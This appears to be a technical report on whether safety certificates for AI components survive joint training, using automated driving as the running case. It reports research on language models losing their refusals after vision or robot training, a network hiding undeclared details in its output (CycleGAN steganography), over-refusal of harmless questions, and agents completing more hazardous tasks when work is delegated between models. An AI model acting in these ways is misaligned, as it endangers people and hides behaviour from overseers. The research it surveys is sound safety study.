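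New model parameters reach a car as a software update. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a UN working paper on AI in cars. According to the summary, regulated safety systems don't learn in the field, and retraining creates a new system version that needs to be verified, validated and assessed again before release under Regulation 156. The working paper isn't binding, but its approach matches aviation's treatment of changed software.

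### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which other countries can write into their own law. The EU is expected to bring the UN Regulation into its approval system quickly, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The US doesn't adopt UN Regulations automatically, but its road safety agency has asked for public comments on the technical regulation.

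The UN Regulation is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July. The regulation, provisionally number 185, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. China has its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

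Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, proof that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitoring after sale and a data recorder. These requirements concern the company or the complete driving system. In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomes the framework as "strictly technology-neutral" in *Shaping the standard* (2026).

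The safety benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal for the accompanying guidance that treats no method of applying this benchmark as better than another. A manufacturer could therefore base its safety case on tested components or on how the whole car drives. If a whole-car case depends on what a component does, the manufacturer also needs evidence about that component.

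### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Developers disagree about which of these cases to build. In 2022, Rueß and Burton's *Safe AI* treated an experimental Nvidia car trained end to end, from sensor data to controls, as an exception to the usual separation of sensing from planning. Tesla now uses end-to-end training in its driver-assistance product, and Waymo uses it too. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined, and that end-to-end training improves the whole network together.

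The argument about interfaces is sound as far as it goes. Suppose that two children stand at the same spot on the kerb, one watching the car and the other chasing a ball. The detector sends the planner the same list in both cases: one pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, on the right. The car should slow down more for the second child, but no planner that sees only the list can tell the children apart. In general, if x is the camera image and z is the list computed from it, the best possible planner using x has a loss no higher than the best possible planner using z:

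min over g of average ℓ(g(x), y) ≤ min over h of average ℓ(h(z), y).

The best possible planner that has the image must do at least as well as the best one that has only the list, because it can compute the list for itself. But a company has to train a real planner on limited data, and Salay and colleagues note that an end-to-end system sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set. Hancock and colleagues measured gains in simulated driving when they trained both parts together, which suggests that the benefit can occur in practice.

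C could also keep the interface and add each pedestrian's posture and gaze to the list, or send learned embeddings alongside it. Embeddings keep more information, but they make the list weaker as evidence because the planner may learn to use them and ignore the list. A test showing that the list is accurate supports a claim about the car only if the planner relies on the list.

The other end-to-end argument is that only the performance of the whole vehicle matters. EU law partly supports this, since it defines unreasonable risk by comparing the vehicle's overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle. But it is hard to get enough evidence. The Commission's regulation gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). When r equals the limit, this chance falls to 5% at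 a T of about 3/r, or 30 million hours, so C needs about that many hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles amount to about 10 million hours at 20 miles per hour, spread over many software versions.

Each joint training run creates a new version, and C would need a reason to count hours driven by the old version toward the new one. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes only about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and C could repeat that test after each run. Developers can reduce the driving they need by counting minor crashes, which are much more common than deaths, or by using simulation, but they must then show that the substitute predicts serious harm.

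Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who lead the Israeli driving-system supplier Mobileye, argued in 2024 for a "compound" system of several engineered parts over a single end-to-end network. Mobileye's self-driving design has two redundant perception channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning. They argued that even if an analyst can find a part of the network that detects pedestrians, retraining on slightly different data can rearrange the structure arbitrarily, so there is no stable unit to assess. They recommended using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal a possible error.

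Redundancy is valuable, but less so when detectors tend to fail in the same conditions. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million encounters. Suppose instead that all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each detector independently misses 1 in 10. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both now fail together in 1 encounter in 10,000, 100 times as often. Using different kinds of sensor reduces these shared failures because darkness, for example, affects a camera much more than lidar.

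Joint training can undermine redundancy. If the camera channel misses a pedestrian but the lidar channel finds them and the car brakes correctly, the miss adds nothing to the driving loss, so the camera channel may get worse wherever lidar does well. C would have to train the channels separately, or at least test each one alone, before treating them as two chances to find the same pedestrian.

Component tests don't show that a vehicle is safe either, because they count harmless and dangerous misses equally. Combining them with tests of the whole car makes a stronger case. This is harder when the components have no agreed interface, but some separate checks are still possible with end-to-end training.

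Waymo's onboard trajectory checker is one example. Salay and colleagues suggested a similar "safety envelope", a set of known safe behaviours from which the learned component must choose. C could keep such a checker out of joint training and test it against a fixed specification. The checker would also need its own way of detecting pedestrians, because if it relied on the jointly trained detector, it would approve a path through anyone the detector had missed.

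## What experiments show joint training does to a component

Integrator C's driving loss doesn't keep the detector's miss rate from rising, but the rate won't necessarily rise. Finding out requires measuring the same component before and after training. Researchers have done this most often with language models trained to handle images or control robots. The experiments show three effects that matter for a certificate. A component can lose a property that earlier training gave it, it can stop doing its named job while the system still gets the right answers, and it can pass on information that its interface doesn't describe. In some experiments, the component was unharmed or improved.

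### Refusals lost when a language model gains vision

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained it further to answer questions about images. They first removed everything in the new data that a safety classifier or an image filter flagged, because harmful examples might have undone the refusals. They sent the model harmful text requests, with no image, before and after this training.

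Harmful responses rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, so a buyer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the increase. The classifier that judged the responses had also cleaned the data, so the increase came in kinds of harm that it could recognise and should already have filtered out.

One welcome change was that the new model refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It refused 19.6% of them, compared with 68% for the original model. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer almost anything.

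With images, 96.2% of responses to harmful requests were harmful. This figure doesn't measure a decline from the original model, which couldn't take images. An image can also weaken refusals without retraining. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of harmful requests with an image and 1.91% of the same requests without one.

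Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with VLGuard, a set of safety examples that use images. They either mixed these examples into the vision training or added them in a separate stage afterwards.

| Version of LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | Harmful responses to text | Harmful responses with images | Refusals of harmless questions | Average score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
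| Vision training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| Vision and safety training mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| Vision training, then safety training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |

Mixing fixed the responses to images but did little for text. Separate safety training fixed both, but the model went back to refusing most harmless questions. Its low average on image tasks comes mainly from one of the three tests, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.01. Guessing would score about 50 on that test because each question has two possible answers, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

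The other repairs also had costs:

- Preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and rewards the better one, cut harmful text responses from 64.7% to 19.5% in a different starting model, Tulu-2. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42%. When the preference data contained only text, 90.8% of responses with images were still harmful.
- Freezing layers 6 to 14 of the language model during vision training reduced harmful text responses from 58.6% to 41.3%, in a comparison with a slightly different baseline. Freezing the earlier or later layers instead didn't help. Even the best of these versions was about four times as harmful as the original.
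- Averaging the parameters of two versions, with a weight of 0.4 on the safety-trained one and 0.6 on one with extra image conversations, brought harmful responses below 1% on both text and images, with an image-task score of 61.6. The researchers chose the weights using these same benchmarks. When they repeated the method on another language model, Vicuna, harmful responses were again around 1%, but the image-task score fell from 61.1 to 49.4.

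Vision training had also made Vicuna much less safe, raising its rate of harmful text responses from 11.6% to 58.7%. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and share an architecture, so the two results are less independent than they look. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on, labelling the responses by hand. The vision-language model gave more harmful responses in every pair, though the comparison used only 40 questions.

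*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VLGuard, reports better results with it. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on Vicuna. In one test, Vicuna answered 9.5% of unsafe questions and LLaVA answered 26.5%. General language scores also fell, from 55.5 for Vicuna to 49.0 for LLaVA, so joint training can weaken more than refusals. Retraining LLaVA without the harmful examples the researchers had found in its data lowered the share of unsafe questions it answered only to 22.5%. When they mixed in about 3,000 safety examples, 0.3% of the training data, LLaVA answered 4% of the unsafe questions and 82.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 91.2% of the harmless ones before.

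They also found a likely reason for the excessive refusals in the table. After extra training on safety examples alone, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of harmless questions, but it answered 80.8% when 5,000 ordinary examples were added. Lee and colleagues' separate safety stage also had no ordinary examples. It is less clear why mixing worked on text in one study and not in the other. The tests explain part of the difference, since most of the 44.8% comes from a benchmark of disguised requests, which are harder to recognise than plain ones.

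Safety training can restore refusals in newer models too, but it can also make them refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model that refused 78% of harmful requests when asked questions about an image, but only 9.7% when asked to locate something in it. Safety training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. The same paper cites an experiment in which training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95%. Integrators therefore can't assume that a repair that worked on an older component will work on theirs.

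### What happened to models built on Qwen2.5

Some newer products use a single model to both interpret and generate images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these unified models with a benchmark called Uni-SafeBench, which includes 630 malicious text-only requests. Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 98.1% of them. Of two unified models built on it, Bagel responded safely to 51.4% and Tar-7B to 66%. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of text responses, so judging errors can't explain gaps this large.

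The comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop. The Bagel and Tar-7B teams each changed the architecture, training objectives and data in their own way. Isolating the effect of image generation would require training two copies of Qwen on matched data, one with image generation and one without. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude only that current training recipes don't reliably preserve the language model's safety.

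A large drop is avoidable. Show-o2, another unified model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 89.4%. Qwen2.5-VL, a safety-aligned model that adds image understanding to a Qwen2.5 language model but doesn't generate images, scored 98.7%. Its refusals may have survived the training on images, or its developers may have restored them afterwards. Uni-SafeBench tests only the finished product, so its results can't show which happened.

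The models that kept most of their safety scored much lower on general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.1%, Qwen2.5-VL 53.3% and Show-o2 49.9%. LLaMA-2, by contrast, had kept its general ability but lost its refusals, so a good result on one property is weak evidence about another.

The probability of beginning a response with a refusal was 94.2% for the original Qwen, 17.3% for Tar-7B and less than 0.002% for Bagel. These figures fit the safety scores, but they don't measure safety directly. The judge counted only 27.3% of Qwen's responses as explicit refusals, and most of the others were still safe.

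### Robot models that no longer answer questions

Training a vision-language model to control robots can remove most of its ability to answer questions about images. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and two robot models, π0-FAST and π0.5, made by training it on demonstrations of movements. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of questions correctly on a standard image test, while π0-FAST answered 9.9% and π0.5 answered 8.2%. On three sets of simulated manipulation tasks, π0-FAST succeeded 70% to 88% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 88% to 96% of the time, so the loss could not be detected from their success rates.

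Training π0.5 on language as well as actions did not prevent this. Other training recipes did better. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), accuracy on four image and reasoning tests fell by 0.6 to 6.3 percentage points during robot training. It dropped early and then partly recovered, so the result depended on when the developers stopped training.

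Aissi and colleagues recovered most of PaliGemma's ability without retraining either model. For each layer they subtracted the original parameters from the robot model's parameters and split the difference into separate directions of change, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. They then chose how much of each direction to keep:

merged layer = original layer + Σ αₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ.

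Here uₖvₖᵀ is one direction, σₖ is its size, and αₖ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting every αₖ to 0 gives the original layer, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model's. The researchers adjusted these numbers to make the merged model good at both captions and movements. For π0.5, the merged model scored 48.7% on the image questions and succeeded in 88% to 93% of manipulation tasks. A plain average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST scored 21.7% on the questions and failed every manipulation task. Even the successful merge is a new version, so neither PaliGemma's test results nor π0.5's apply to it.

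A model can get better at controlling a robot without losing its language ability. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model with standard training could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even in text alone. A different training objective, which made the choice of action depend strongly on the instruction, preserved conversation and raised average task success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The evidence on conversation consists of examples rather than a benchmark score. *PriorVLA* (2026) also relies on examples, in which ordinary training disturbed a robot model's answers to a few image questions and a more conservative method kept them coherent. *Actions as Language* (2025) instead writes the robot's movements as language, so that the new data resembles what the model already knows and a small adapter is enough to learn it. Some loss may still be hard to avoid. *ChatVLA-2* (2025) tried to retain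 the original model's knowledge but reported that many abilities disappeared anyway.

Training metrics can also fail to show the problem. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how researchers further trained OpenVLA, an open robot model, for a real robot arm. Accuracy on the training data soon reached 100%, but the model gave markedly different outputs on examples the researchers had earlier used to check that it worked. They had no separate validation set that could have shown this during training.

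Language-model agents trained as a team can likewise keep one safety property while another weakens, as happened with Avalon-M1.

### Damage that appears only after a second run

Products often go through several training runs, and each run can look harmless when tested alone. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that produces both text and images. Its text and image abilities share parameters rather than belonging to separate components, so training one can damage the other.

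The researchers measured text ability by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They trained an adapter on Welsh, in which the model had little ability, and perplexity on Welsh fell from 40.7 to 9.56 with no detectable harm to other abilities. Training a new adapter on an anime drawing style also did no detectable harm.

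When the researchers instead trained the Welsh adapter further on the anime style, Welsh perplexity rose to 4,634. Perplexity on ordinary English rose from 12.16 to 229.8, and when prompted to continue an English sentence, the model produced only blank space. Its MMLU score fell only from 47.7% to 47.2%. MMLU was scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers, which doesn't require the model to write anything, so a certifier relying on it would not have noticed that the model could no longer write.

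The training objective for the images placed no constraint on the text. In another run the researchers added a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those of the original Janus-Pro:

total loss = image loss + λ · KL(new ‖ original),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. English perplexity ended at 13.53, close to the original 13.71, and the model learned the drawing style equally well. Welsh ended at 168.8, much better than 4,634 but still worse than before any Welsh training. The penalty pulled the model towards the original, which barely knew Welsh. If a supplier's certificate covers a property that came from a later training stage, the integrator has to use the version from that stage as the reference.

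Most results come from a single run on one model, and the longest sequence had three runs. Repeating the damaging image run with a different random start produced the collapse again, so it was probably not due to chance.

### Modules that don't do what their names say

A component can also fail at its own job without affecting the system's score. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studied networks made of small modules such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", for example, the network should find the dogs, filter for the black ones, count both groups and compare the numbers. The researchers trained all the modules together using only the final answer, true or false.

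The researchers then had experts mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples. They compared these with the real outputs using F1, which combines the share of selected regions that are correct with the share of correct regions that the module selects. A perfect F1 is 1, but the way the network divided up the images limited it to 0.89. The network answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its modules had an F1 of 0.11, so anyone who read their outputs as an explanation of the answer would usually have been wrong.

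The design of the count module was partly responsible. It was a flexible network that received image features as well as the output of the earlier modules, so it could do some of their work. When the researchers replaced it with one that only added up the probabilities it received, F1 rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 68.4%. Their best version reached an F1 of 0.47 with 68.7% accuracy. It used a more carefully designed count module, trained find and filter on labelled examples before the joint training, and hid words that a module didn't need.

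In a second network, which answered questions about written passages, extra training on the correct outputs of some modules cut the error in module outputs from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised the system's score, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a module that could produce the answer directly also made the others more faithful, but lowered the system's score from 63.5 to 60.8.

*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of the field, describes another modular network that drifted less. Its modules mostly did what their names suggested, although one had turned into a preprocessing step.

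These results are a warning for Integrator C, but they don't measure what would happen to Vendor A's detector. Most of the modules first learned their jobs during joint training, so they had no proven ability to lose. The find and filter modules that were trained early on labelled examples come closest to a purchased component. In the version that added only this early training to the more careful count module, find scored 0.39 after joint training. The researchers give no score from before joint training, so the size of any loss is unknown.

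Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with faithful modules coped better with new kinds of question only when the task used text. They trained the text network on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. In three similar tests with images, faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. An auditor who wants to argue that a faithful detector makes the whole car more robust therefore needs evidence from that car.

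### Information the interface doesn't describe

The modules in the image network pass each other a list of probabilities, one for each region of the image. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, the find module assigned meaningless probabilities to most regions, yet the count module gave the right answer, three. The flexible count module used the probabilities to weight features of the image, so numbers that were wrong as probabilities could still help it count. The list had the agreed format, with one number between 0 and 1 for every region, so it would have passed a format check.

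Modules also received extra information through their word inputs. A find module looking for the "car" in "red car" receives a numerical representation of that word, but the network computes this representation from the whole sentence, so it may also contain "red". The find module can then search for red cars, leaving the filter module nothing to do. Removing the unneeded words raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 and lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%, which suggests that some of the network's accuracy had depended on this shortcut.

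The best-known example is CycleGAN, a method that trains two image networks together. One network might turn an aerial photograph into a street map, while the other turns the map back into a photograph. The training rewards a close match between the original photograph and the reconstructed one, although an ordinary map leaves out details such as objects on a roof. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) showed that the first network hid these details in the map as a faint pattern that people can hardly see, and that the second network used the pattern to restore them.

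Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. They first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to identify its species. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the predictions carried information beyond the concepts, and that the obvious remedies did not fully prevent this.

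The same thing could happen in C's car. Suppose the detector lists a pedestrian whenever its confidence is at least 0.50, and sends the planner that confidence to two decimal places. Joint training might lead the detector to report 0.97 for people about to step into the road and 0.93 for people standing still, and the planner to brake earlier for the first group. The 51 possible values from 0.50 to 1.00 can carry up to log₂ 51, or about 5.7, bits of undeclared information about each pedestrian. Vendor A's test counts only whether the detector reports the person, so it treats all 51 values alike. The car may drive better because of the hidden signal, but C could lose that benefit by rounding the confidence or replacing the planner, and would not learn of this risk from the interface specification.

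### Components that improved or stayed the same

Training with another component can also make a model better at its own job. *Better Together* (2025) trained an image classifier alongside a text model, using images and text that didn't describe each other. Accuracy at recognising car models rose from 79.45% with images alone to 84.23% when both models changed, and to 84.87% when the text model stayed frozen. On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, accuracy was 66.20% with images alone, 65.80% when both models changed, and 66.72% when the text model stayed frozen. The gain on cars is large, but the differences on SUN397 are small enough that they could be chance.

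*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports a large gain from training an image encoder together with the rest of a search model, even though the encoder was already strong. The gain is in the combined model's performance on tasks involving images, so it doesn't show whether the encoder alone improved. According to the same report, earlier evidence on whether to freeze image encoders is mixed.

A component is certain to stay the same only if its parameters are frozen. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) adds images, audio and video to a text search model whose parameters stay frozen. Text queries pass only through those parameters, which match the original bit for bit, so text results can't get worse. The developers also tried training the text model through an adapter, which didn't improve text results in either of the two versions they tested. Results for every other kind of input improved in the version with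 0.9 billion parameters but got worse in the version with 2.3 billion, so a trial on the smaller version would have misled the developers about the larger one.

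## How a component that was not retrained can still fail

If Integrator C freezes the planner during joint training, it can rule out damage from changed parameters by comparing the planner's file with the baseline version. But the planner may still fail more often if C retrains the detector, which supplies the planner's inputs in C's car. Vendor B measured the planner's failure rate on a particular set of inputs, and retraining the detector changes the inputs the planner receives.

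### The same planner with different inputs

This can happen even if every new input stays in the range that Vendor B tested, because a failure rate is an average over a mix of easy and hard inputs. Suppose the planner fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters when the reported position of a pedestrian is steady, and in 1 of 100 when it jumps around between video frames. In Vendor B's tests the position jumped in 4% of encounters, so the planner just met its limit of 1 in 2,000:

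0.96 × 1/10,000 + 0.04 × 1/100 ≈ 1/2,000.

If the retrained detector's positions jump in 20% of encounters, the same planner fails about four times as often:

0.80 × 1/10,000 + 0.20 × 1/100 ≈ 1/480.

A frozen detector can have the same problem when C retrains only the planner. The planner determines where the car goes and therefore what the camera sees. If the new planner drives closer to parked cars, the detector will have to find more partly hidden pedestrians.

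Models that read images show some evidence of this effect. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) reports that, for the same image and prompt, taking the image encoder's output from a different layer changes how safe the responses are, even when the language model has had safety training. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the weaker refusals of vision-language models to images moving the model's internal representations away from those of the text on which it learned to refuse. Shifting the representations back while the model runs recovers much of the lost safety without retraining. *MMAligner* (2026) also finds that what a model learned from text about refusing remains active when it receives images. Developers of these models often retrain the language model too, so changed inputs may be only part of the explanation.

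### When a better component makes the system worse

Wu and colleagues studied what happens downstream when engineers improve an upstream model. They call the update a self-defeating improvement if the upstream model gets better at its own task and a downstream model gets worse, even after the engineers retrain the downstream model to suit the new inputs. If v and w are the old upstream and downstream models, v′ and w′ are the new ones, and ℓ is the loss of each on a fixed test, then

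ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v), but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w).

To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's loss into parts. Write L(w, v) for the downstream loss when w runs on the output of v, and L* for the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Let w₁ be the best possible downstream model for v's output, and w₂ the best one of the type the engineers chose, such as a network of a certain size. Then

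L(w, v) − L* = [L(w₁, v) − L*] + [L(w₂, v) − L(w₁, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w₂, v)].

From left to right, the brackets contain:

- The upstream error, which is the loss that remains even with an ideal downstream model, because v's output lacks something the task needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike. A downstream model that identifies breeds would then get worse.
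- The downstream approximation error, which comes from the limits of the chosen type of model. If the downstream model can separate two classes only with a straight line, it may do worse when more accurate inputs put the true boundary on a curve.
- The downstream estimation error, which is the gap between the model the engineers actually trained and the best one of its type. It can grow if the new inputs require a more complicated rule and there are too few examples to learn it from.

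The same equation applies to a frozen planner, since the intermediate terms cancel for any w. The last bracket measures how badly the old planner fits the new detector. If the new detector overestimates every distance by 20%, an ideal planner could allow for that, so all the additional loss is in the last bracket. C could remove that loss by retraining the planner or correcting the distances.

### Better depth estimates, worse detection

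Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system that detects cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. A depth model estimates disparity, the distance each point shifts between the two images, which is larger for nearby objects. The system converts the disparities into a 3D point cloud, in which separate models detect cars and pedestrians.

The researchers trained one depth model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained car and pedestrian detectors of two designs on each depth model's output. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres.

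| Detector | With the original depth model | With the improved depth model | With true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both designs. The new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The researchers therefore attribute the decline to upstream error.

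This doesn't explain Point-RCNN's large drop in score on pedestrians, because the depth estimates had improved at the distances the test covered. Noisier points for distant pedestrians in the training data probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the improved depth model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20 with Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 with Frustum PointNet. This only returned Point-RCNN to about its score before the update.

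True depth gave much higher scores in every row, so accurate depth does help detection. The update reduced the average error but increased the errors that mattered most for cars.

No training signal passed from the detectors to the depth model, so this kind of harm doesn't depend on joint training. A vendor could cause it with an ordinary update. Such swaps are common, and *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes teams that replace one model, such as the document retriever, while keeping the language model fixed. Joint training might even prevent some cases, because the depth model would learn which errors affect the detectors. But it might not help both detectors if one needs accuracy at long range and the other at short range.

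The experiment doesn't show how frozen detectors would have performed, because the researchers trained new detectors for each depth model. A frozen detector might well have done worse, since it could not have adapted.

### Errors that offset each other

Improving one component can also do harm if its error had been cancelling another component's error. Suppose a car has a camera that places pedestrians 3 metres too far away and a radar that places them 3 metres too near. The planner averages the two distances and gets the right answer. If the vendor corrects the camera, the average becomes 1.5 metres too short. Retraining the planner would solve this, because it could learn to add 1.5 metres.

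Retraining the planner can't help if an update to another component removes information the planner needs. Suppose a car's camera misses 3 pedestrians in 100 and its lidar misses 1 in 100, but they never miss the same person. The car brakes if either sensor reports someone, so it brakes for everyone. An update then cuts the camera's misses to 1 in 100, but the person it misses is always the one the lidar misses too. The car now fails to brake for 1 pedestrian in 100, even though the camera has improved. Retraining the planner can't fix this because neither sensor reports that person.

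Wu and colleagues call this part of the upstream error the upstream compatibility error, because the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. A similar problem arises when measuring a component's contribution by removing it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) points out that in layered defences against malicious prompts, removing one layer also changes what the later layers receive.

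### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Two components can be unsafe together even if nobody has updated either of them. Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer files but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can email anyone but has no access to the files. Neither can leak customer data alone. If the company connects them, the first can pass a file to the second, which can email it to a stranger.

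*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states this as a theorem. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce others. An agent that starts with the set A can reach everything in cl(A) by applying the rules repeatedly, and A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability. The theorem is that there are safe sets A and B whose union is unsafe.

The proof needs only one rule, which is that reading files and sending email together make a leak possible:

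cl({read}) = {read}
cl({send}) = {send}
cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The proof assumes that someone knows all the rules and has a complete list of what is forbidden. It also assumes that agents never lose a capability and that connecting them pools everything they can do. In practice, an integrator may be able to prevent this pooling, for example with a filter that stops customer files from reaching the email agent.

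The theorem shows that two safe agents can be unsafe together, not that they always are. If every rule needed only one capability, two safe agents would always be safe together, because one of them could reach alone any forbidden result that the pair could reach. When some rules need several capabilities, the pair is unsafe only if it has all the capabilities in a forbidden combination. An integrator that knows both agents' capabilities can check this with little computation by pooling the two lists and applying the rules, but it can't infer the answer from two certificates showing only that each agent is safe alone.

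Rules of this kind seem to be common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. Most of these dependencies may be harmless, and an automatic method identified many of them.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give another proof, based on messages. One agent sends a fixed number, and the other runs a dangerous program only if it receives a particular number. Each is harmless alone, and the pair is dangerous only if the numbers match. They also prove that no list of approved agents can allow exactly the safe pairs:

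- Sender 1 with receiver 2 is safe, so both must be on the list.
- Sender 2 with receiver 1 is safe, so they must be on it too.
- The list then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

A stricter list could still keep every pair safe by leaving out both receivers, but this would ban some harmless pairs. An auditor could also analyse the whole system as one larger agent. If the system's memory and running time are limited, this always gives an answer in principle, but the number of cases multiplies with each agent. For example, two agents with a million possible states each have a trillion possible combined states.

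### How models behave among other models

The proofs show that safe components can fail together, and several recent experiments measure how often models behave differently when they work with other models. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents on 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions, where the danger became apparent only during the work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when working alone, and in 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work and gave Claude the pieces. A task counted as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm. The researchers attribute the increase to the way a subtask can hide the purpose of the whole task. This resembles the case of C's frozen planner, since Claude was the same model with different inputs. However, the conditions weren't quite equal, because Claude had at most 15 steps alone and up to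 25 in the team.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 hazardous tasks on single agents and on pairs in which one copy of a model delegated to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% as a pair. The completion rate also rose from 14.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Max and from 22.5% to 36.7% for GPT-5, but fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

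Some of the increases may be smaller than they look. The pairs worked under instructions that pressured the delegating agent to finish, and without those instructions DeepSeek's rate was 46.9%. The researchers also defined full execution as carrying out the delegated instruction, even when the delegating agent had removed the harmful part, as DeepSeek did in 24.5% of tasks. If all of those tasks were harmless, DeepSeek's rate as a pair would still be at least 53.1%. The same correction could remove the whole increase for Qwen and GPT-5.

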